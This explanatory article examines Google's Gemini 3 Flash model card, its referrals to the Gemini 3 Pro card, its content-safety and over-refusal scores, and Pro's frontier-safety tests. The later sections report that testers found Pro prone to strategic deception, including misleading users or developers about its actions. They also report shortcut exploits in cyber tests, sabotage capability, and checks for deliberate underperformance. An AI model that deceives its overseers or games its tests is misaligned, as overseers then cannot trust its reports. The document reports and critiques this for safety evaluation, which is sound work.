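# Google's Gemini 3 Flash Model Card of December 2025

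## What the card contains and what it leaves to the Gemini 3 Pro card

Gemini 3 Flash is a Google AI model that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. It belongs to the Gemini 3 series, which *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) introduced on 18 November 2025 with a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Flash followed on 17 December. Google uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models. Google's launch announcement, *Gemini 3 Flash*, states that developers pay $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) puts the cost at less than a quarter of Pro's.

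Google placed Gemini 3 Flash below Pro. Woodward (2025), in *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app*, told users that Pro "remains the best choice for advanced math and code". The gap was small on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Google reported 90.4% for Flash and 91.9% for Pro, and Flash scored higher on one coding benchmark. Flash also had the more prominent place in Google's products. On release, it replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the default model in the Gemini app, free of charge, and began rolling out as the default in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Hassabis and colleagues reported that the app had more than 650 million monthly users when Gemini 3 launched.

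In 2026, Google DeepMind published cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* in May, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* in July, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* in August and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* in September. Each model is based on the one before.

A model card is a developer's short public document on a model's design, uses, limits and safety tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) is five pages long and has 21 entries. The reader has to consult Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for nine of them. A tenth entry, on severe risks, relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

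That vocabulary comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), or FSF, the lab's published rules for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, applied when Flash was released. Version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), followed on 17 April 2026.

The rules are based on critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities it would need. The CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and speeding up or automating AI research. Some exploratory CCLs cover misalignment, where the concern is that the model itself undermines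 human control. For instance, a model reaches the CBRN level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough extra help, compared with having no generative AI, to add expected harm "at severe scale".

An alert threshold is set below a CCL. Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to test how near a model is to a CCL, and a model meets the alert threshold when its results suggest that a CCL may be reached before the next assessment. Google DeepMind then has to work out how close the model is to the CCL, analyse the risk and draw up a response plan, but it can still release the model. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cybersecurity but, in Google DeepMind's judgement, not the CCL. Under the framework, a model that reaches no CCL counts as posing an acceptable level of severe risk.

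### What Google DeepMind states in the card itself

According to the card, Gemini 3 Flash can take into account up to a million tokens at once (its context window) and write up to 64,000 tokens in reply. Developers can use "thinking levels" to trade quality against cost and delay. The entry on dependencies states only that Gemini 3 Flash "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". This is apparently the reason for nearly all the referrals to the Pro card, but Google DeepMind does not explain how the two models are related. It may have trained Flash on Pro's outputs, cut down Pro's network or done something else.

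According to the card, Google trained Flash on its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), using the software JAX and ML Pathways. This passage is the same as the Pro card's except for the model's name. It omits the number and generation of chips, the training time and the energy used.

The card gives benchmark results as of December 2025 and links to a separate page on evaluation methods. In the main comparison, Google DeepMind reports that Flash "significantly outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, on a range of tests. The card recommends Flash for agentic workflows (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools), everyday coding, reasoning and planning, and the analysis of mixed media.

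Safety takes up most of the last two pages, where three entries provide information of their own. One is a table of five automated content-safety scores, each given as a change from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than an absolute score.

The card also covers red teaming, in which specialists from outside the development team deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Google DeepMind reports that Flash met its launch thresholds for child safety and did as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better on content policies generally. The testers also looked for problems beyond the strict policies and found "no egregious concerns". The card gives no numbers for any of this, so a reader cannot tell how many people tested the model or for how long, how often they succeeded, or where the child-safety thresholds lie. The developer's statement that the checks went well is some evidence, but an outsider cannot judge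 how strong it is.

The one-paragraph frontier safety entry contains no results from severe-risk tests of Flash. Google DeepMind judged Flash acceptable to deploy based on the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

### What the reader finds in the Gemini 3 Pro card

The other nine entries consist of little more than a pointer. The table shows what stands at the far end of each.

| Entry in the Flash card | What the Gemini 3 Pro card contains |
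|---|---|
| Architecture | A sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. No size. |
| Training dataset | Kinds of data and ways of getting it. No named sources, amounts or proportions. |
| Training data processing | Removal of duplicates, respect for websites' robots.txt instructions, filtering for safety and quality. |
| Distribution | Six channels: the Gemini app, Vertex AI, AI Studio, the Gemini API, AI Mode and the coding platform Antigravity. |
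| Known limitations | Hallucinations (confident false statements), occasional slowness or timeouts, knowledge that ends in January 2025. |
| Acceptable usage | Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, with four kinds of forbidden system. |
| Evaluation approach | Automated and human evaluations during and after training, human and automated red teaming, ethics and safety reviews, FSF testing. |
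| Safety policies | Six kinds of content to prevent: child sexual abuse and exploitation; hate speech; dangerous content, such as promoting suicide; harassment; sexually explicit content; medical advice against scientific or medical consensus. |
| Risks and mitigations | Two main risks: jailbreaks, and possible degradation in conversations of many turns. Mitigations from dataset filtering to safety filters in the products. |

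Some of the material that the Flash card leaves to the Gemini 3 Pro card clearly applies to Flash too. For example, Google DeepMind presents the six safety policies as policies for Gemini in general. Other entries are about Pro in particular. The Pro card gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and a reader has to assume that it holds for Flash. The Pro card's evaluation approach lists what Google DeepMind did to Pro, including automated red teaming. The Flash card has results from human red teaming only, so readers can only infer whether anyone ran automated red teaming on Flash.

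Of the material the Flash card leaves to the Pro card, the risks apply least well to Flash. Google DeepMind describes Pro's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro but "still an open research problem". The relevant comparison for Flash is with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model it replaced in the app, and neither card includes it. Google DeepMind also doesn't explain whether it is the quality of the answers or the model's adherence to its safety policies that degrades in a long conversation, and these are rather different problems for a free default chatbot.

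Google DeepMind's May 2026 card for Gemini 3.5 Flash refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Flash card for nine entries. The Gemini 3 Flash card has text for two of these, hardware and software. For the other seven (architecture, training dataset, data processing, limitations, acceptable usage, evaluation approach, safety policies), it only refers the reader to another card. Someone who wants to know what content Gemini 3.5 Flash should refuse to produce must therefore open the 3.5 Flash card, then the 3 Flash card, then the 3 Pro card. For risks and mitigations, the 3.5 Flash card refers the reader to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card instead.

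### Training data

The entry on training data names the wrong model. Google DeepMind writes that Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro, then directs the reader to the Pro card for the training dataset of "Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different Google model that generates pictures. The link goes to the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro card, so the sentence was most likely left over from another card. The error probably misleads nobody for long, but it suggests that no one read the entry closely before publication.

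Outside scorers have assessed an earlier version of the linked text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average score was about 41 out of 100. Google was in the middle group, and its score was six points lower than in 2024. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

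The index came out in December 2025, the same month as Flash, but it does not cover Gemini 3. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists Gemini 2.5 as Google's entry on its results page, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Wan and colleagues note that they settled all scores before October 2025, when one of them joined Google. The scores therefore apply to the Flash card only to the extent that its wording matches Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5.

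Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces the answers that Google submitted, and the central sentence, about a "large-scale, diverse collection of data", recurs nearly word for word in the Gemini 3 Pro card. The scorers gave it no point for data acquisition methods, because Google had not used the index's categories and had opened its list with "for example", which left unclear whether the list was complete. They also gave it no point for domain composition (the shares of news, code, social media and so on), because they found no specific information in it. Across the 20 indicators on training data, Google received five points, two of them for synthetic data (data generated by AI models). Google argued under several indicators that detailed reporting would help attackers to poison the data or reconstruct it.

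The Gemini 3 Pro card goes further than the text the scorers saw. In a second paragraph, Google DeepMind lists public datasets, crawled data, licensed data, data from users of Google products, data from its own workforce and synthetic data. These match the index's categories almost one to one. If someone scored the new text, the zero for acquisition methods might well become a point, but the zero for domain composition would very likely remain.

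### Which version of the card

Google DeepMind reserves the right to update its cards "from time to time", and the Flash card gives only a month, December 2025, as its date. The description above is based on the PDF as of 20 December 2025, three days after the release. Later readers should check whether either card has changed, since nine entries in the Flash card depend on the Pro card.

Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists the date on which each card was published or updated. These dates are reliable only if the laboratory records its changes, and it has not always done so on the cards themselves. For example, a copy of the Gemini 3 Pro card stored in March 2026 is still dated November 2025. Yet it describes Pro as a model that "now features Deep Think mode", a setting for longer reasoning on hard problems, and reports that safety evaluations in that mode gave results consistent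 with the original ones. Those evaluations were unfinished at the launch on 18 November. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that they were "taking extra time for safety evaluations" before offering the mode to subscribers, and the trade publication The Stack reported the same day that testing was still going on. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) announced the mode's release to subscribers on 4 December. So someone at Google DeepMind added the passages after the launch, most likely in December or later, without changing the card's date.

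Google DeepMind has marked revisions in earlier cards. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has a "published/updated" line with an exact day, and the *Gemini 2.5 Flash* card has a footnote about a change in naming throughout the card.

Where there is no such mark, readers can compare stored copies, some of which are in web archives. Trackers such as ConductAtlas (2026) also keep dated versions of certain cards and summarise the differences. Between July and August 2026, ConductAtlas recorded a change to the web version of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, but the only difference was a new list of links to other cards.

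Google's developer page *Gemini 3 Flash preview*, as stored in September 2026, still listed the model as a preview and dated its latest update to December 2025. If a later copy of the card has different safety scores, the cause is therefore probably a change in Google's tests or in the card's text rather than in the model.

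## How to read the content-safety scores

The card's five safety scores are changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash on tests that Google DeepMind graded with software rather than people. Three of the tests measure how often a model breaks Google's safety policies. The other two assess how it refuses and how often it refuses without good reason. The "better if" column below comes from Google DeepMind's later cards, since the original doesn't include one.

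| Test | What it measures | Change | Better if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Policy violations in answers to written prompts | -3.1% | Lower | Better |
| Multilingual safety | Policy violations across several languages | +0.1% (non-egregious) | Lower | Slightly worse |
| Image-to-text safety | Policy violations in answers to prompts with images | -2.3% | Lower | Better |
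| Tone | How objective the model sounds when it refuses | +3.8% | Higher | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | Refusals of borderline prompts that the model could have answered safely | -10.4% | Lower | Better |

### Working out the signs

Google DeepMind describes the scores as increases or decreases "in performance". Taken literally, that would make -3.1% a decline in safety. Only the colour shows whether a score is an improvement (green) or a regression (red), and readers lose the colour if they copy the table as plain text or print it in black and white.

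Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), from six months earlier, includes a written explanation of the scores. In the safety rows, a decrease means fewer violations than the comparison model and an increase means more. For tone, a positive number is an improvement. The Gemini 3 Flash card has no such explanation.

The row on unjustified refusals is the easiest to misread. Its 10.4% fall appears to be an improvement, because the row's title refers to refusals and, in the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind marked a rise in it as "non-egregious", a tag it uses only for losses. But Google DeepMind also describes the row as measuring the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that a higher score is better. That was true of the instruction-following row, which had a similar description and the same place in the older card.

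In the Gemini 3 Flash table, lower scores are very likely better in the safety and refusal rows, and higher scores in the tone row. Google DeepMind labels the rows "Lower is better" and "Higher is better" in this way in its Gemini 3.6 Flash card of July 2026, and the row names and descriptions match those of December 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a card from the same month for a smaller model, describes a rise of 5.32 in the refusal row as a "slight regression". Both July cards give the changes in percentage points, so "-3.1%" means that the rate fell by 3.1 points, for instance from 10% to 6.9%.

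On this reading, four rows improved and one got worse by a tenth of a point.

### Google DeepMind's summary of the table

Google DeepMind writes that, overall, Gemini 3 Flash outperforms Gemini 2.5 Flash on safety and tone, "while keeping unjustified refusals low". The claim about safety and tone is fair if "overall" allows for the slightly worse multilingual score.

If the refusals row is a simple percentage of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash must have wrongly refused at least 10.4% of them, because the rate fell by 10.4 points and can't go below zero. Oddly, Google DeepMind described this large improvement as if little had changed. The card gives neither model's rate, so readers can't tell whether the new one is low. It would be 0.6% if the old rate was 11%, but 29.6% if the old rate was 40%.

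The sentence is also a stock one. Google DeepMind used it for Gemini 3 Pro, although unjustified refusals had risen and two of the three safety rows had got worse. It appears again in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), where no score moved by more than 0.33 points and two safety rows were slightly worse. From July 2026 the summaries match the results more closely. For example, in the September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind acknowledges that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly", though violations rose by 5.4 points. It is therefore better to skip the summary and read the rows.

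### Why the starting rate matters

The same percentage-point change can be a big or small improvement, depending on the starting rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the policies in 4.1% of its text answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 1.0%. That fall of 3.1 points would remove about three quarters of the violations. If the rates were instead 23.1% and 20.0%, the same fall would remove only about 13% of the violations, and one answer in five would still break the policies.

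Google has published some absolute violation rates for older models, but from a different kind of test. In its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini models tried to get dangerous content out of a target model, adjusting their attacks according to how other models judged the answers. The violation rate was 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 26.9% figure is not a valid substitute for the starting rate missing from the Gemini 3 Flash table, since attackers that learn from their failures probably find more violations than a fixed set of prompts does. Still, the figures show that Google can publish absolute rates as well as changes.

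The model card also gives neither the number of prompts nor error margins. With 1,000 prompts per model and violation rates around 5% (again, invented figures), chance alone could easily move the difference between two models by 1.9 points in either direction. With 10,000 prompts the margin would be about 0.6 points, and it would probably be smaller if both models answered the same prompts. Under any of these assumptions, the multilingual change of 0.1 points is indistinguishable from zero. The falls of 3.1 points and, for images, 2.3 points would probably be real, though with 1,000 prompts the image result is not far outside the margin.

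### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Flash

The model card compares Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had itself done worse than its predecessor on these tests. Google DeepMind reported that the April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 4.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash in the text test and 9.6 points higher in the image test. News outlets covered these results in early May, around the time Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls.

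Some coverage mistook a rise in percentage points for a relative increase. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. According to the AI-written summary in its entry *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), the model produced "4.1% more unsafe text". The rise was 4.1 percentage points, which would have meant 41% more unsafe text if the old rate had been 10%. The OECD classed the case as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

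In the June 2025 card, Google attributed the safety losses to training the model to follow instructions better, which made it more willing to take on prompts that earlier models "may have incorrectly refused". Some evidence supports this. *Gemini 2.5* acknowledges that the 2.0 models had refused many harmless requests, and the April preview scored 30.1 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on instruction following. But by the general release in June, the safety losses had grown to 8.7 points for text and 12.9 for images, while instruction following had gained only another 3.4 points.

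So the improvements in Gemini 3 Flash start from a weak baseline. The fall of 3.1 points and the earlier rise of 8.7 come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that Google has reversed about a third of that rise.

### Comparing Gemini cards with one another

Google DeepMind repeatedly warns in its model cards that it has revised its automated tests and prompt sets, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. Each row of the following table compares two models on the version of the tests current at the time. All changes are in percentage points.

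| Model and date of card | Compared with | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | -10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Dec 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | -3.1 | +0.1 | -2.3 | +3.8 | -10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | -3.9 | -2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | -1.35 | -5.45 | 0 | -3.31 | +0.25 |
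| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Aug 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | -0.48 | 0 | -0.47 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sept 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | -0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Adding up a column would work only if each model had the same score in its own card as in its successor's. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash had a violation rate of 5% on the December prompts and 9% on a harder set in May (invented figures). Gemini 3.5 Flash's 3.9-point improvement would then start from 9%, so subtracting it from 5% would not give the newer model's violation rate on either test.

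Google's documents from mid-2025 suggest how large the effect can be. *Gemini 2.5* compares Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. If those figures are percentage points, as in the cards, subtracting them gives Gemini 2.5 Flash a violation rate 1.2 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's in the image test. The June 2025 card compares the two models directly and gives a difference of 12.9 points, or 9.6 for the preview. For text, the difference is 4.5 points by subtraction and 8.7 in the card. The most likely reason is that the tests differed, although the report may also have used another version of the model.

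The direction of each comparison is still meaningful. For example, each of the four later Flash models wrongly refused slightly more borderline prompts than the model before it. The sum of those increases, 2.99 points, means little.

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash are easy to confuse because -10.4 appears in both, for text safety in Pro and for unjustified refusals in Flash. A model that refused everything would never break a content policy, so the safety scores have to be read together with the refusal score. Pro broke the policies much less often in text than its older comparison model but refused more, so some of its gain may be extra caution. Flash improved on both text safety and refusals, which is harder to achieve by making a model more cautious or less cautious overall. This doesn't mean Flash is safer than Pro, because each was compared with a different older model.

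In *Gemini 3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the Pro table when it came out. He was disappointed that unjustified refusals had got worse, which he attributed mostly to risk aversion, and he judged the information and its presentation "importantly worse than how Anthropic or OpenAI handle this topic". Only his complaint about presentation applies to Flash.

### The manual review

Automated graders make mistakes, so reviewers at Google DeepMind checked the answers that the graders had flagged. They concluded that these were "overwhelmingly" either false positives (acceptable answers wrongly marked as violations) or not egregious.

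Unlike a false positive, a violation that is not egregious still breaks the policies. Google DeepMind doesn't give the split between the two, the number of answers its reviewers read or its definition of "egregious". It also doesn't describe the remaining cases that the word "overwhelmingly" allows for. Reading flagged answers can't reveal violations that the software missed. If grading errors can produce a false loss, they can also produce a false gain, but Google DeepMind reports a conclusion only about the losses.

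In the corresponding passage from June 2025, Google DeepMind added that the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction. The Gemini 3 Flash card keeps the sentence but omits that detail. Later Flash cards repeat the shortened sentence, including the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reports a multilingual rise of 5.4 points. It is therefore hard to know how much checking supports the sentence in any given case.

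### Red teaming and the child-safety thresholds

Another weakness of the automated tests is that Google uses them during development. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the developers turn the safety policies into automated tests and use the results to guide successive versions of a model. A model may therefore end up better at these tests than at safety in general. Testers from outside the development team offer a more independent check, but the card gives no numbers for their results.

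The card also leaves unclear how independent the check was. For the 2.5 models, Google described "arms-length" assurance evaluations, run by a separate group that withheld its prompts from the developers so that they could not train towards them. These evaluations included the child-safety thresholds. The Gemini 3 cards list the child-safety result under human red teaming and omit the statement about withheld prompts. The developers still receive "high-level findings". Google DeepMind may well have kept the old practice, but the card doesn't establish this. The testers were also Google employees, at least by July 2026, when Google DeepMind placed them in the company's Trust & Safety organisation.

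The red teamers judged Gemini 3 Flash's performance on content policies "similar or improved" compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "similar" rating can accompany lower automated scores. In June 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash performed similarly to Gemini 2.0 Flash in the assurance evaluations, but the same card showed losses of 8.7 and 12.9 points in the automated evaluations. Either the assurance evaluations missed the problems behind those losses, or the evaluators considered them minor. The red teamers' judgment of Gemini 3 Flash is therefore consistent with its automated gains but does little to confirm them.

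For child safety, the model card reports only that the model passed. Google DeepMind does not disclose the launch thresholds, which expert teams at Google set, or how far the model was above them. It has good reasons to keep the prompts in this area secret, but those reasons apply much less to the thresholds. And if meeting the thresholds really is a condition of launch, a model that failed would not have been released, so the card for a released model would almost certainly report a pass.

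## The Gemini 3 Pro tests that the card relies on

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) contains the severe-risk results for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that Pro had not reached a CCL in any of five domains and was acceptable to deploy.

| Domain | What a model at the CCL could do | Alert threshold | Version of Pro tested |
|---|---|---|---|
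| CBRN | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale | Not met | Earlier version, with limited checks on the final one |
| Cybersecurity | Give enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Met | Final version |
| Harmful manipulation | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | Not met | Several versions, including the final one |
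| Machine-learning research | Replace any Google team that works on AI capabilities at similar cost, or substantially speed up AI progress | Not met | Several versions, including the final one |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Understand its situation and evade oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | No separate verdict | Earlier version |

Experts made the final judgements, and Google DeepMind says it allows a safety margin by applying mitigations if it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL. But the text gives no numerical value for any alert threshold or CCL, so readers can see Pro's scores but not how far Pro was from either. Mowshowitz found the document "highly frustrating to read" because it withheld or obscured key information, though he did not believe that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem.

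### CBRN

Google DeepMind used multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red teaming. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but not on a virology troubleshooting test. Google DeepMind treats these scores as weak evidence because such knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

Pro's open-ended answers were mostly accurate, but they added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that people with low to medium resources would need. The red teamers compared Pro with a web-only baseline and found minimal uplift in all four CBRN areas, mostly time saved. Outside testers similarly concluded that, for chemical and biological risks, Pro might save time for technically trained users but was of little use to others and sometimes made them worse off. Outside testers rated its potential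 for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had met the CBRN alert threshold, and Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Pro did not meet the threshold, even though it scored higher on some of the biology questions. Google DeepMind attributes this to version 3.0 of its framework, which gives more weight to expected harm in the real world and less to capability in isolation. That may well be a better standard, but it means the difference in alert status isn't evidence that Pro is less capable than Deep Think. Mowshowitz thought Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge (practical skill that people rarely write down) and had no good plan for noticing when a model acquired it.

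Google DeepMind also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) refers to the laboratory by its new name, Active Site. Google DeepMind did not disclose the results, which annoyed Mowshowitz, but they have since been published. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of participants with AI completed the full set of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, and that the difference was not significant.

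This weakly supports Google DeepMind's reading. The trial had 153 participants, and those percentages amount to only four or five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on completion. The trial also predates Gemini 3.

### Cybersecurity

Gemini 2.5 Pro had already met the cybersecurity alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher. The older of Google DeepMind's two test sets has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, each covering a single difficult step in an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models.

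Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in 3% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 75, so passing a challenge doesn't show that Pro can solve it reliably. This leniency makes sense for a warning test, since an attacker can also keep trying.

The jump from six to 11 may not be entirely due to the model. Gemini 3 Pro had a longer step limit and extra tools, including web search, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that the results are not strictly comparable. It also lists more attempts among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, but its own figures show that two of the older models had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

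Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges. Google DeepMind counted both as solved because its experts thought that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier and that Pro could probably have managed without them. Mowshowitz considered the shortcuts "more rather than less troubling" because the model had in effect hacked a test of its hacking ability.

Google DeepMind places Pro below the CCL mainly because the model failed to complete any of a newer set of 13 challenges, each of which simulates a complete attack with several stages. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary and doesn't report how many stages Pro completed, so readers can't tell whether it failed early or late in each attack.

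For the underlying risk analysis, Google DeepMind worked with experts to estimate what each phase of more than ten major cyberattacks had cost and how much AI could reduce that cost. A model that automated half of an attack could therefore make it much cheaper, even if the model never completed one. Pro's result of zero is good evidence that it can't carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it would help a skilled attacker.

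Outside testers found Pro faster than people at some well-defined tasks but weaker on hard ones. Google DeepMind judged these findings consistent with its own results. Mowshowitz, who was more worried, objected that Pro had passed the old test and that Google was relying on a new one it wouldn't show. He believed that Gemini 3 probably gave attackers substantial uplift.

### Harmful manipulation

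Google DeepMind ran a study with 610 people recruited online in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro had significantly more effect than the flashcards. The two models did not differ significantly from each other, and Google DeepMind reports that the results were not near the alert threshold.

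The results are odds ratios, and Mowshowitz rightly complained that the two he quoted, 3.44 and 3.57, mean little without a base rate. An odds ratio of 3.57 would mean that about 3.5% of chatbot users changed their minds if 1% of flashcard readers did, but about 78% if 50% of flashcard readers did. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the chatbot was both told to persuade and given a list of manipulative techniques, so nobody can tell how much the techniques contributed. This matters less for the CCL, which concerns how much influence the model can have, not how it gets it.

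Google DeepMind separately measured propensity, meaning how often the models used manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help a simulated user reach a decision. Google DeepMind doesn't report the rates. It saw no evidence that the extra cues made Gemini 3 Pro more effective, and the CCL depends on effectiveness. The propensity result is arguably more relevant than the effectiveness result to someone who simply asks a chatbot for advice.

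Outside testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. They did not test how persuasive the model was.

### Machine-learning research

For this domain, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. It left out two that need internet access. On each of the remaining five, Pro had a budget of 32 hours, split into 16 attempts of two hours, and in four of the five tasks only the best attempt counted. (In the fifth, the model can't see its own scores and so can't pick out its best attempt. Google DeepMind used the average there.)

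Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its aggregate score was "substantially below" the alert threshold. Mowshowitz accepted this conclusion but noted that Pro now beat the human reference score on two of the five tasks.

RE-Bench covers only a small part of what AI researchers do. Google DeepMind argues that a model with low scores even on this narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. The argument works only for low scores, since a model could do well on five engineering tasks and still be unable to replace a research team.

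Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research if Google used it for that work. They found it more capable of this than earlier Gemini models, but it didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They judged it unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe this way on its own, and Google DeepMind's experts agreed.

### Misalignment and the deception finding

Google DeepMind calls its misalignment tests exploratory and has no explicit rule for what level of risk is acceptable in this domain. Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, broadly in line with the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind concluded that Pro lacked the abilities needed to reach the CCLs.

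Those scores measure what Pro can do. Outside testers also found that it has "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Strategic deception here includes misleading a user or developer about what the model has done. Google DeepMind doesn't describe the circumstances or give a rate, so it is hard to tell how worrying the finding is.

Google DeepMind's experts accepted that such behaviour could affect users in rare real-world situations where Pro acts as an agent. They considered severe harm very unlikely because Pro is not good enough at stealth and situational awareness, rather than because it lacks the propensity for such behaviour.

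Mowshowitz agreed that catastrophe was not a risk at this level but disputed the reason. He thought a highly capable and severely misaligned model would be dangerous even without those two abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined the same premise in Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro and found it was not established. The conclusion about severe harm may still be correct, but low scores on 15 challenges support it only if the premise holds.

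Low scores would also be misleading if the model had recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every domain, and its staff read some transcripts from the machine-learning and misalignment tests. They found cases in which Pro recognised that its environment was artificial, but none in which it underperformed on purpose. Such checks depend partly on the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind rated 99.98% of the reasoning transcripts comprehensible, but Mowshowitz noted that comprehensible reasoning isn't always faithful to what the model is doing.

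### Results from an earlier version of Pro

Some of the results come from what Google DeepMind calls a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, not the released model. These are the results of the full set of CBRN tests, the misalignment tests and all the external testing, including the deception finding.

Google DeepMind justified carrying the results over by comparing the two versions on its general capability evaluations, which cover areas such as reasoning, coding and languages. It found no "material capability change". For CBRN, it also ran limited additional tests on the final version and saw too little difference to repeat the full set. For misalignment, it simply expected performance to be similar.

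This is a reasonable argument for capabilities, particularly for CBRN, where Google DeepMind checked the final version directly. It is weaker for propensities, because late changes in training can make a model more or less deceptive without much effect on its coding or reasoning scores. The released Pro may therefore behave better or worse than the version that outside testers saw. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how the versions differed or how large a change would have to be to count as material.

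The summary table in the Gemini 3 Pro model card lists the CBRN and misalignment results under "Gemini 3 Pro" without mentioning an earlier version. Readers have to open the longer document to learn about it.

### Precautionary mitigations

Although Pro had reached neither CCL, Google DeepMind kept mitigations in place for CBRN and cybersecurity as a precaution. It says these "may include" filtering users' queries, fine-tuning towards its safety guidelines, and filtering and processing other inputs. They are meant to stop Pro from giving concrete help with an attack while still allowing generic or textbook information. Pro may, for instance, analyse publicly known software vulnerabilities or help with defensive coding.

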